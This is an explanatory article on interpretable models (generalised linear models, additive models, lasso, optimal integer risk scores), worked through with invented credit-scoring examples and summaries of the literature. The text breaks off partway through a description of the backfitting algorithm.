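# Generalised linear models, generalised additive models and decision trees as interpretable models, and what they cost to build

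## What makes a statistical model a white box?

A predictive model is a white box if a person can read its fitted form and see how the inputs produce the output. The classical examples are generalised linear models, generalised additive models and small decision trees. A generalised linear model (GLM) multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a prediction. A generalised additive model (GAM) works the same way but can replace any of the weights with a curve. A decision tree sends each case through a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a prediction. A black-box model, such as a neural network or a sum of hundreds of trees, has a fitted form too complicated for a person to follow.

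*BAM* (2026), which proposes a new additive model, and *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) both use the term "glass-box", while other authors use "transparent" or "inherently interpretable" to mean much the same thing. Such models are in everyday use. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, a GLM for yes-or-no outcomes, and gives interpretability as a reason. The paper's later magazine version gives the example of a refused applicant, who may want the lender's reasons in order to strengthen the next application or contest a false premise.

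### Predicting from a table

All these models take tabular data, meaning rows and columns in which each column is a named measurement. The eight borrowers below are invented.

| Borrower | Debt as % of yearly income | Late payments in two years | Age of oldest account (years) | Defaulted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0 | 12 | no |
| B | 42 | 3 | 4 | yes |
| C | 28 | 1 | 9 | no |
| D | 55 | 0 | 2 | yes |
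| E | 33 | 1 | 15 | no |
| F | 48 | 2 | 6 | yes |
| G | 20 | 0 | 3 | no |
| H | 51 | 1 | 7 | yes |

A lender wants to predict the last column for new applicants from the three columns before it. Those three columns are the features, which are the inputs in the form the model receives them. A feature may be raw, like the count of late payments, or constructed, like the debt percentage, which someone had to compute from two sums of money. Fitting, or training, a model means choosing its numbers (weights, curves or cut-off points) so that its predictions come close to the known outcomes.

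Suppose the lender uses borrowers A to F as training data and holds back G and H as test data. The rule "predict default if debt exceeds 40% of income" gets all six training rows and both test rows right. The rule "predict default if debt is exactly 42, 48 or 55% of income" also gets all six training rows right, but it wrongly predicts that H, at 51%, will repay. The second rule is overfitted, meaning that it matches accidental details of the training rows instead of the pattern behind them, and only rows held back from training reveal this. In practice, two test rows would be too few to judge a rule. The second rule is as readable as the first, since a model can have either readability or accuracy without the other.

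Three measures of accuracy come up again and again. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the lender ranks borrowers A to F by late payments alone, the defaulter comes out ahead in six of the nine possible pairs and ties in one, which gives an AUC of 6.5/9, or 0.72. For numerical outcomes the common measure is $R^2$, which is one minus the model's squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the average:

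$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect model has an $R^2$ of 1, and a model that predicts worse than the average does has an $R^2$ below 0. Deviance is twice the gap in log-likelihood between a model that fits every observation exactly and the model being assessed, so lower is better. With a yes-or-no outcome, each case adds $-2\ln p$ to the deviance, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A defaulter with a predicted risk of 0.8 adds 0.45, and one with a predicted risk of 0.1 adds 4.6. Confident mistakes therefore add heavily to deviance, whereas AUC depends only on the order of the predictions.

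### Complicated or merely secret

A "black box" can be a model too complicated for anyone to comprehend or a proprietary model whose owner keeps the formula secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) separates these two meanings, though a model can fit both.

Neural networks are black boxes because their calculations are too complicated for anyone to follow from data to output. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, as Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* points out. A recent example is TabPFN, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that makes predictions from tables. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that TabPFN's internal activations have some interpretable structure, but that researchers still understand very little about how such networks compute their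 predictions.

Rudin's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. She cites evidence that COMPAS is secret but not complicated. Outsiders know which features go into a complicated but open model and can study its parts, whereas they may not even be able to submit test cases to a secret one. Rudin adds that owners of a simple secret model have a reason to complicate it, because competitors could otherwise work out the formula.

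Whether a model's form makes it a white box or a black box depends only on how complicated it is. Secrecy is a separate problem, which publishing the model would solve. Publication would not make a sum of a thousand trees easier to understand, since anyone can already print out every tree and still not understand the model.

### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

When a model is too complicated to read, analysts often use a post-hoc explanation, which is a separate and usually approximate account of what a trained black-box model does. One common method is to fit a simple second model to the black box's predictions. In Rudin's example, the resulting explanation is that the black box predicts a higher risk of default on a new loan for people who are behind on current credit.

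Rudin objects that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful to it. If it were, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. A second model can also match the black box's predictions while relying on different features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. The linear model therefore doesn't establish that COMPAS depends on race, although COMPAS may still do so.

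The objection is strongest against stand-in models of this sort. Some post-hoc methods work without approximation. An analyst can change one input, rerun the black box and plot the new prediction, and *Methods Overview* counts such plots as faithful to the raw predictions, though each covers only one case and one feature. Lipton stresses that post-hoc methods also let the analyst keep the opaque model's predictive accuracy.

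Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well the model matches the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures the relationships in the fitted model. A simple model gives high descriptive accuracy with almost no extra work, but may lose predictive accuracy on complex data. Explaining a black box post hoc instead risks losing descriptive accuracy.

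The line between white-box models and post-hoc explanation is still a little blurred. An analyst can explain one prediction of a linear model by multiplying each weight by the difference between that feature's value and its average. *Methods Overview* observes that the results are Shapley values, which most people class as post-hoc explanation, so in this case reading the model directly gives the same result as a post-hoc method.

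### Three notions of transparency

"A person can read it" is still vague. Lipton complained that papers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished three possible meanings.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the fitted numbers and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The 40% debt rule is a trivial example. Murdoch and colleagues give a more serious one, a list of seven if-then statements for the risk of stroke within a year. Other researchers built the list from the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

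A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that someone can put into words. Lipton's examples are a tree node that stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150" and a weight in a linear model that stands for the strength of association between a feature and the outcome. Heavily engineered features can make a model less decomposable because the inputs themselves become hard to explain.

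Algorithmic transparency concerns the fitting procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on new data, provided that no feature duplicates a combination of the others. Lipton wrote that the procedures for fitting deep neural networks worked well, but that nobody could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

A model can be transparent in one way but not in another. A linear model with 10,000 features has a transparent fitting procedure and perhaps meaningful parts, but no one can simulate it by hand. A person can simulate a short decision rule even if an obscure search procedure produced it.

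### Understanding of a model, and understanding with it

If the lender's fitted model has a positive weight on late payments, anyone who reads that weight knows how one more late payment changes the model's output. They may still not know whether late payments have anything to do with why people default. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, calls the first kind of understanding understanding *of* a model and the second understanding *with* a model, which means using the model to learn about the world.

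The distinction resolves some disputes about linear models. Lipton warned that their weights are fragile. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Räz accepts that this is a real problem but classes it as one of understanding with the model. In both versions of the flu model, the reader knows exactly what the fitted function does but can't take the sign of the weight as a fact about vaccines.

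A white-box form guarantees only that people can understand the model itself. To understand the world through it, according to *Methods Overview*, they must also assume that the model's structure reflects the world. That assumption is harder to defend when another model predicts better. Philosophers disagree about how far understanding the model and understanding the world depend on each other. Räz reports Sullivan's view that people already understand machine-learning models well enough to learn about the world with them, which he and Beisbart reject. Whichever side is right, understanding the model matters because someone who wants to challenge a prediction has to know what the model predicts and for whom.

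### Which models qualify, and how far

By convention, according to *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), linear regression and decision trees count as transparent, and random forests (averages of many trees) and deep neural networks as opaque. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a comparison of sixteen interpretable methods, are more specific and assign each method a main notion. Linear regression, logistic regression and other GLMs qualify as decomposable, because each feature has its own weight. So do GAMs, including explainable boosting machines, which build their curves out of many small trees: the computation is heavy, but the reader can inspect each feature's curve separately. Decision trees qualify as simulatable, provided that the analyst limits their depth. Billa and colleagues also admit k-nearest neighbours,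 which predicts from the most similar stored cases, as algorithmically transparent, though its membership is disputed. (They stretch Lipton's term here, from an understood fitting procedure to an open path from input to output.)

None of these labels applies to a family of models at every size. Rudin cites psychologists' estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. A GLM with 500 weights is still decomposable in the sense that the lender can look up any one of them, but nobody can keep all of them in mind at once. A tree with 500 leaves, or end points, is slightly different. If it is balanced, about nine tests lead to any leaf, so the lender can easily trace one applicant's prediction without understanding the tree as a whole. Lipton concluded that neither linear models nor trees are intrinsically interpretable, and that a large enough model of either kind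 could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Räz prefers to treat interpretability as a matter of degree. Four things lower it: more inputs, a larger model, more irregular curves for single features, and more complicated interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. These factors do not add up to a single score. A small tree, for example, can involve interactions among several features and still be easy to read, because the interactions are expressed as yes-or-no tests.

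Researchers also disagree on how small a model must be to count as simulatable. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) sets the limit at a linear regression with two variables or a tree with four leaves. Billa and colleagues let their trees grow to a depth of six, which allows up to 64 leaves, and still call them simulatable. Murdoch and colleagues define simulatability relative to the intended reader, and a credit analyst will understand a table of weights better than most applicants would. Attempts to replace such judgements with a formula have had odd results; Billa and colleagues mention one earlier set of criteria that ranked decision trees low on interpretability. They compared their sixteen methods on predictive performance and training time, and did not try to measure interpretability.

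## What does a generalised linear model let you read off?

A reader who knows how a generalised linear model converts its weighted sum into a prediction can work out exactly how each feature changes that prediction. Nelder and Wedderburn (1972), in *Generalized linear models*, named the family and showed that a single fitting procedure worked for models that statisticians had treated separately. Their examples covered the normal distribution for measurements, the binomial for yes-or-no outcomes, the Poisson for counts and the gamma for skewed positive amounts. Before then, analysts typically used a full Newton–Raphson search to fit all of these models except ordinary linear regression, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Generalized linear models*. In 1974 Nelder coordinated the development of GLIM, a program for fitting the whole family.

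### One formula and three choices

Every GLM has the form

$$g(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid x]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Here $\mathrm{E}[Y \mid x]$ is the expected outcome for a case with features $x$, and $g$ is the link function, which maps that expectation to the sum. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the value of the sum when every feature is zero, and each $\beta_j$ is the coefficient, or weight, of one feature.

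The analyst chooses the distribution of the outcome, the link function and the features. The first two choices usually go together:

| Model | Outcome | Link | Effect of one more unit of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | a measurement, such as money lost on a loan | none (identity) | adds $\beta$ to the expected outcome |
| Logistic regression | yes or no, such as default | log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$ |
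| Poisson regression | a count, such as late payments next year | logarithm | multiplies the expected count by $e^{\beta}$ |

The sum in a generalised linear model only has to be linear in the coefficients, as Greenwell points out in *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*. So a feature can be the logarithm or square of a raw column, or the product of two, although someone has to think of it and construct it.

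Fitting means finding the coefficients under which the observed outcomes are most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. For linear regression, one least-squares calculation does this. The other models generally have no such formula, so Nelder and Wedderburn's procedure, now known as iteratively reweighted least squares, replaces the problem with a series of linear regressions:

1. Start with a rough prediction $\mu_i$ for each row and convert it to the link scale, $\eta_i = g(\mu_i)$.
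2. Give each row a working outcome, $z_i = \eta_i + (y_i - \mu_i)\,g'(\mu_i)$. This is the current value plus the prediction error, translated to the link scale.
3. Give each row a weight, which is larger when its working outcome is more precise. In logistic regression the weight is $p_i(1-p_i)$.
4. Fit a weighted linear regression to the working outcomes, compute new predictions from it and return to step 2. Stop when the coefficients no longer change.

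Suppose a logistic model with only an intercept is fitted to a hundred borrowers, ten of whom default. If every prediction starts at 0.5, the working outcome is +2 for each defaulter and −2 for everyone else. The average is −1.6, which corresponds to a default probability of 0.17. The next three rounds give −2.09, −2.19 and −2.20, and the last corresponds to a probability of 0.10, the observed default rate.

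The fitting procedure doesn't always converge. Among the invented borrowers A to F, every defaulter has more debt than every non-defaulter, so a larger coefficient on debt always fits those six rows slightly better, and the coefficient grows without limit.

### A logistic coefficient, worked through

Suppose that the lender has more data and fits the following model (the numbers are again invented):

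$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -3.9 + 0.05 \times \text{debt} + 0.7 \times \text{late payments} - 0.1 \times \text{account age}$$

Debt is a percentage of yearly income and account age is in years. An applicant with 30% debt, one late payment and a five-year-old account has a sum of −2.2, which converts to a default probability of 0.10. One more late payment adds 0.7 to the sum, which multiplies the odds of default by $e^{0.7}$, or about 2.01. The odds rise from 1:9 to about 2:9, and the probability rises to about 0.18.

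A second applicant, with 60% debt, three late payments and a twelve-year-old account, has a sum of 0 and a probability of 0.50. One more late payment doubles this applicant's odds too, but the probability rises to about 0.67.

| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 8 |
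| 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 17 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 18.1 | 0.95 | 5 |

On the log-odds scale, a coefficient gives the exact effect of a one-unit increase, and that effect is the same for every applicant. Greenwell calls GLM coefficients exact explanations of a model's output in this sense. On the probability scale, the effect depends on the applicant's starting probability $p$. The slope is $\beta p(1-p)$, which is steepest at $p = 0.5$, so one unit can add at most a quarter of the coefficient to the probability. For late payments, that maximum is 17.5 percentage points. Someone who reads "the odds double" as "the risk doubles" will be almost right about an applicant at 1% and badly wrong about one at 50%. Only user tests can establish how often people make this mistake.

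The size of a coefficient also depends on the variable's units. The coefficient on debt is much smaller than the one on late payments, but it applies to a single percentage point, and 14 points of debt count for as much as one late payment.

### What "other features held fixed" means

A coefficient compares two cases that differ by one unit in one feature and have the same values for every other feature in the model. Its meaning therefore depends on which other features the model includes, sometimes in unexpected ways.

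Suppose that half of the lender's applicants resemble the first applicant above and half the second, and that late payments are equally common in both halves. One more late payment for everyone raises the average default probability from 0.30 to 0.43, which multiplies the odds by only 1.73. A logistic model without the features that separate the two halves would therefore give late payments a coefficient of about 0.55 instead of 0.7. Both coefficients are correct, but 0.7 compares applicants with the same debt and account age, while 0.55 compares applicants in general. In linear regression, omitting features that are uncorrelated with late payments wouldn't change the coefficient.

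Interactions also change what a coefficient means. If the analyst adds the product of late payments and account age as a feature, the coefficient on late payments alone applies only to someone whose oldest account is zero years old. Analysts often subtract a typical value, say eight years, from account age before multiplying, so that the coefficient applies to someone whose oldest account is eight years old.

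### Correlated features

A coefficient is read with the other features held fixed, but the data may contain few cases that allow this comparison. Suppose the lender adds monthly repayments as a share of income, which has a correlation of 0.95 with debt. Hardly any borrowers have high debt and low repayments, so the data provide little basis for dividing the weight between the two features.

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. In linear regression, its square is

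$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n s_j^2} \times \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors, $n$ the number of rows, $s_j^2$ the variance of the feature and $R_j^2$ the $R^2$ from predicting that feature with the others. With two features, $R_j^2$ is their squared correlation. A correlation of 0.95 therefore multiplies the standard error by $1/\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2}$, or about 3.2. Other GLMs behave similarly, though the row weights alter the exact figure.

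A coefficient of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.2 has a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 1.1, so it is clearly positive. With a standard error of 0.64, the interval runs from about −0.6 to 2.0, and even the sign is in doubt. The lender would need about ten times as many borrowers to recover the original precision. Predictions lose much less accuracy, at least if debt and repayments still move together in new applicants, because many ways of splitting the weight between the two give nearly the same total. A model can therefore predict reliably even if its coefficients change sign when an analyst refits it on next year's data.

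### Coefficients and causes: the Table 2 fallacy

Even a precisely estimated coefficient is not necessarily a causal effect. In a typical medical paper, Table 2 lists adjusted odds ratios for the exposure under study and for the other variables in the model. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warn that such a table encourages readers to treat all of these numbers as the same kind of effect, which they usually are not.

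Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the ten-year risk of stroke. They assume that age and smoking affect the chances of both infection and stroke, so the analyst puts all three features into a logistic regression. If those assumptions hold, the HIV coefficient is the total effect of infection on the log-odds of stroke. The smoking coefficient is only a direct effect, because holding HIV status fixed removes the part of smoking's influence that acts through HIV. The age coefficient leaves out the influence of age through both smoking and HIV.

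Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured factor that affects smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient remains valid, because adjusting for smoking blocks the only connection between this factor and HIV. The smoking coefficient now mixes the effect of smoking with that of the unmeasured factor. The age coefficient is also biased, because age and the unmeasured factor both influence smoking. Among people who smoke the same amount, the two therefore become associated, even if they are unrelated in the population. A reader cannot tell from the fitted coefficients that only the HIV coefficient is a valid causal estimate.

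One remedy is to report only the coefficient of the exposure under study and list the adjustment variables in a footnote. Another is to fit a separate model for each effect of interest. *Reflection on modern methods* likewise says that a different exposure generally needs a different model. Despite this advice, Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018) found the practice still common in published work in *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy*. Westreich and Greenland add that wanting a tidy table may also discourage analysts from fitting curves, whose coefficients have no simple interpretation, even when a curve would describe the data better.

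The lender has the same problem, since heavy debt probably causes some late payments. Suppose ten extra percentage points of debt lead to half an extra late payment on average. The debt coefficient gives an effect of 0.5 on the log-odds scale for those ten points, but this excludes roughly another 0.35 that comes through late payments. The omission matters if a refused applicant asks whether paying off debt would make default less likely, but not if the lender only wants to rank applicants.

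### Shortening the model with the lasso

A model with fewer features is easier to read, and an analyst with fifty columns may want to keep five. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, complained that the usual way of picking a subset was unstable, because small changes in the data could lead to very different selections. The established alternative, ridge regression, shrinks all coefficients smoothly but sets none of them to zero. Tibshirani's lasso minimises the squared error subject to a limit on the total size of the coefficients:

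$$\min_{\beta} \sum_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j |\beta_j| \le t$$

The analyst first puts the features on a common scale and usually chooses $t$ by checking predictions on held-out data. For GLMs, the log-likelihood replaces the squared error.

The reason the lasso makes some coefficients exactly zero is easiest to see when the features are uncorrelated. In that case, the lasso moves every least-squares coefficient towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. If the amount is 0.3, coefficients of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.6, 0.1 and 0. Ridge regression would divide all three by the same number, which leaves all of them in the model.

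Tibshirani used the lasso to predict the logarithm of prostate-specific antigen from eight features of men about to have surgery for prostate cancer. The lasso kept three features: cancer volume, prostate weight and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. Best-subset selection chose the same three. He then refitted the lasso to 200 resampled versions of the data, keeping the limit constant. The middle 90% of the coefficients included zero for every feature except cancer volume and seminal vesicle invasion, so the selection of prostate weight was uncertain.

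Shrinkage also affects what a reader can conclude from the coefficients. If it reduces a logistic coefficient from 0.7 to 0.5, the fitted model multiplies the odds by 1.65 for each unit increase in the feature. That figure describes the model exactly but underestimates the association in the data. With three or more correlated features, a lasso coefficient can even have the opposite sign from the least-squares coefficient.

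### Why the best short model is hard to find

Many analysts want the model with the smallest error among models that use at most $k$ features, and the lasso only approximates it. The obvious method for finding it is to fit every combination of $k$ features. There are about 2.1 million combinations with 50 features and $k = 5$, and about 17 trillion with 100 features and $k = 10$.

No known fast method solves variable selection in every case. *Variable Selection is Hard* (2014) recounts Natarajan's 1995 proof that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for all cases would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof starts from exact cover, the puzzle of whether you can pick sets from a given collection of three-item sets so that every item is included exactly once. In the regression version, each item is a row, each set is a feature that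 equals 1 for its three items and 0 elsewhere, and the outcome is 1 in every row. With $m$ items, a perfect fit from only $m/3$ features exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. *Variable Selection is Hard* extends the result to algorithms that may use more features and tolerate more error than the best solution.

These are worst-case results, and the problem is often easier on real datasets. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) used mixed-integer optimisation, which handles yes-or-no decisions alongside ordinary numbers, to challenge statisticians' widespread view that the problem was intractable. The usual search method, branch and bound, splits the possible models into groups by forcing some features in and others out, then computes a lower limit on the error of any model in each group. If a group's limit is no lower than the error of the best model found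 so far, the algorithm discards the whole group without fitting its members. When no groups remain, it has proved that its best model is optimal.

*Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) notes that researchers had reported exact solutions for logistic regression with hundreds of features. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (Liu, Lodi and Shafiee, 2026) made calculating the lower limits one to two orders of magnitude faster on ordinary processors, and another order of magnitude faster on graphics processors. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) then processed many groups at once, for a further speedup of up to one to two orders of magnitude over processing them one at a time.

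An exact search doesn't guarantee better predictions. In the simulations in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 2017), best subset selection, the exact search, generally predicted better than the lasso when the signal was strong compared with the noise, and the lasso predicted better when it was weak. A simplified "relaxed" lasso, which undoes some of the shrinkage, did about as well as the better method in both situations. Forward stepwise selection, which adds one feature at a time, performed much like best subset selection. Liu, Lodi and Shafiee argue that exactness matters most when features are numerous or highly correlated, where the lasso can do poorly.

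### Scores that fit on a card

Integer scoring systems simplify a model further by turning the coefficients into small whole numbers that a person can add without a calculator. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a parole score from 0 to 21, and doctors have given newborn babies an Apgar score since the 1950s. A panel of experts chose the features and points for CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of 0 corresponds to a stroke risk of 1.9%, and a total of 6 to 18.2%.

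Other scores began as logistic regressions with rounded coefficients. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) shows how rounding can go wrong, using lasso coefficients of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which drops half the features and removes the difference between the first two. The lasso has also already shrunk the coefficients before they are rounded. Doubling them first would give 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, with a matching change in the table that converts scores to risks, but there are infinitely many possible multipliers.

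RiskSLIM, from Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, avoids rounding by searching directly among whole-number models:

$$\min_{\lambda} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-y_i \langle \lambda, x_i \rangle}\big) + C_0 \lVert \lambda \rVert_0 \quad \text{with each } \lambda_j \in \{-5, \dots, 5\}$$

The first term is the usual logistic loss, with outcomes coded as +1 and −1. The second adds a penalty of $C_0$ for every feature with a nonzero coefficient. This problem is also NP-hard, and RiskSLIM tackles it with branch and bound, using linear approximations to the loss that are quick to compute. The analyst can add requirements, for instance that an earlier seizure must never lower the predicted risk.

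Ustun and Rudin tested RiskSLIM on six datasets, allowing each model at most five features and 20 minutes of computing. They compared it with plain rounding and with pooled methods, which round 1,100 logistic regressions and keep the best result. The optimality gap is the largest share by which a better solution could lower the quantity RiskSLIM minimises.

| Outcome | AUC, plain rounding | AUC, best pooled method | AUC, RiskSLIM | Optimality gap |
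|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.787 | 0.854 | 0.854 | 9.7% |
| Breast cancer | 0.832 | 0.845 | 0.843 | 0% |
| Poisonous mushroom | 0.890 | 0.986 | 0.989 | 0% |
| Rearrest | 0.555 | 0.677 | 0.699 | 3.9% |
| Spam | 0.620 | 0.913 | 0.928 | 27.8% |
| Response to telemarketing | 0.574 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 3.5% |

Plain rounding did badly, partly because it often removed nearly every feature. The careful pooled methods came close to RiskSLIM or matched it on most of the datasets. Scaling the coefficients to fill the range from −5 to 5 before rounding gave better rankings than plain rounding, but its predicted risks were often far from the observed rates. On the income data they were off by 19.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for RiskSLIM.

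The FasterRisk method skips the proof of optimality to save time, and produces a collection of good scores within minutes. Two of its scores for breast lesions, fitted to the same data, have test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859. One subtracts two points for an oval shape, while the other doesn't use oval shape and adds a point for being 45 or older. A feature's absence from a short model is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

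Researchers have since changed both the search method and the objective. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) optimises the value of the resulting decisions at chosen risk thresholds, and *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) optimises a lower bound on AUC. Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, build scores by gradient boosting. For classification, their scores used 60% fewer rules on average than those from AutoScore, a regression-based method, with competitive accuracy.

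Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital to build a score that predicts seizures in intensive care, using 5,427 brain-wave recordings with 87 features. The score, 2HELPS2B, has six items, five worth one point and one worth two. Each point adds 1 to the log-odds of a seizure, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the risk rises from 12% at one point to 27% at two and 50% at three. This short score had an AUC of 0.819, and *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* reports that other studies have since validated it in critically ill patients.

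The doctors then asked for a version with at most four items and several restrictions on which brain-wave patterns they would have to check. RiskSLIM found one with an AUC of 0.801 and proved that no other score within those limits fitted the training data better. The pooled methods reached only about 0.75. A fifth item would have raised the AUC to 0.816, but the gain wasn't enough to justify the extra time needed to check it at the bedside. An ordinary penalised logistic regression with 26 features and unrounded coefficients reached 0.845.

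## How do generalised additive models allow curved effects and stay readable?

A generalised linear model gives a feature the same weight over its whole range. In the lender's logistic model, ten extra percentage points of debt add 0.5 to the log-odds of default, whether the applicant goes from 10% to 20% or from 50% to 60%. An analyst can construct a curved feature by hand, but has to guess a suitable shape first. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, proposed estimating the shape from the data. They replaced each weighted feature with a function of that feature:

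$$g(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid x]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

The link function $g$ and the intercept $\beta_0$ work as in a GLM. Each $f_j$ is a shape function whose value is the contribution of feature $j$ to the sum. If every shape function is a straight line, the model is a GLM. Analysts can also use lines for some features and curves for others.

### Reading the curves

Suppose the lender fits a GAM with an intercept of −2.3 and this shape function for debt (the numbers are invented):

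| Debt as % of yearly income | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the log-odds of default | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

An applicant has 50% debt, one late payment (+0.3 on its own curve) and a five-year-old account (+0.2). The sum is −0.7, which converts to a default probability of 0.33. With 30% debt, the sum would be −2.3 and the probability 0.09. A single number no longer describes the effect of debt, because going from 20% to 30% multiplies the odds by only 1.1, while going from 40% to 50% multiplies them by 2.7. But 50% debt contributes +1.1 whatever the applicant's other features, so a plot of the curve shows everything the model does with debt.

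The data cannot determine the height of any one curve, because adding 1 to the debt curve and subtracting 1 from the late-payment curve would leave every prediction unchanged. Analysts therefore centre each curve so that its average over the training rows is zero. A contribution of +1.1 from debt is then 1.1 above debt's average contribution.

In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) fit an additive model to data from 1,030 samples of concrete. In the model, compressive strength rises almost linearly with the amount of cement but depends on water content and age in complicated, nonlinear ways. A linear model would have reduced each of those two curves to a single misleading slope.

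The additive form rules out interactions. Hastie and Tibshirani accepted this restriction because estimating an arbitrary function of many features takes too much data. The lender can estimate the default risk at 50% debt by averaging over borrowers with similar debt, but estimating it for a particular combination of ten features requires borrowers who are similar in all ten. If the features are independent and evenly spread, a neighbourhood that holds a tenth of the borrowers spans a tenth of the range when there is one feature, but 79% of the range of every feature when there are ten. An average over such a wide neighbourhood mostly reflects borrowers unlike the applicant. An additive model avoids this problem because each feature's curve is estimated from borrowers who are similar in that feature alone.

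### Splines and the roughness penalty

The traditional way to represent a shape function is a spline, which is a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. Software builds it as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions:

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k b_k(x)$$

The basis functions $b_k$ are often overlapping bumps, each covering part of the feature's range, and the coefficient $\beta_k$ sets the height of bump $k$. The model is still linear in its coefficients, so it is a GLM with the bumps as features, which the software constructs instead of the modeller.

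With enough bumps, a curve can pass through every data point, which is overfitting. To prevent this, the software maximises the log-likelihood $\ell$ minus a penalty for roughness:

$$\ell(\beta) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j \int f_j''(x)^2 \, dx$$

The second derivative $f_j''$ measures how quickly the slope changes, so the penalty is zero for a straight line and large for a wiggly curve. A very large $\lambda_j$ forces the curve into a straight line, as in a GLM, while a value near zero lets it follow the data closely.

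The analyst can estimate these smoothing parameters instead of setting them by hand, and *Inference and computation with generalized additive models and their extensions* (Wood, 2020) describes two common ways to do so. Cross-validation chooses the values under which the model gives the highest probability to observations left out of the fit. Marginal likelihood treats the penalty as a prior belief that smooth curves are more probable than wiggly ones, and chooses the values that make the data most probable on average across curves drawn from that prior.

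A penalised curve is less flexible than its number of coefficients suggests, so statisticians measure its flexibility in effective degrees of freedom. Wood smooths the record of global mean temperature since 1850 with a spline of 50 basis functions. The estimated penalty reduces the curve to 11.7 effective degrees of freedom, making it about as flexible as an unpenalised curve with twelve coefficients. The number of basis functions therefore matters little as long as it is large enough. In theory, it needs to grow only with about the fifth root of the sample size, so 32 times as many rows require twice as many functions.

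Software usually draws a 95% band around each curve. Wood notes that such bands contain the true curve close to 95% of the time on average across the feature's range, but can be too narrow or too wide at a particular point. The lender should therefore be cautious about relying on the band at exactly 50% debt.

### From backfitting to penalised likelihood

Hastie and Tibshirani estimated the curves one at a time, with an algorithm called backfitting. For a numerical outcome it works as follows:

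1. Set the intercept to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Choose a feature, and subtract from each outcome the intercept and the current values of all the other curves.
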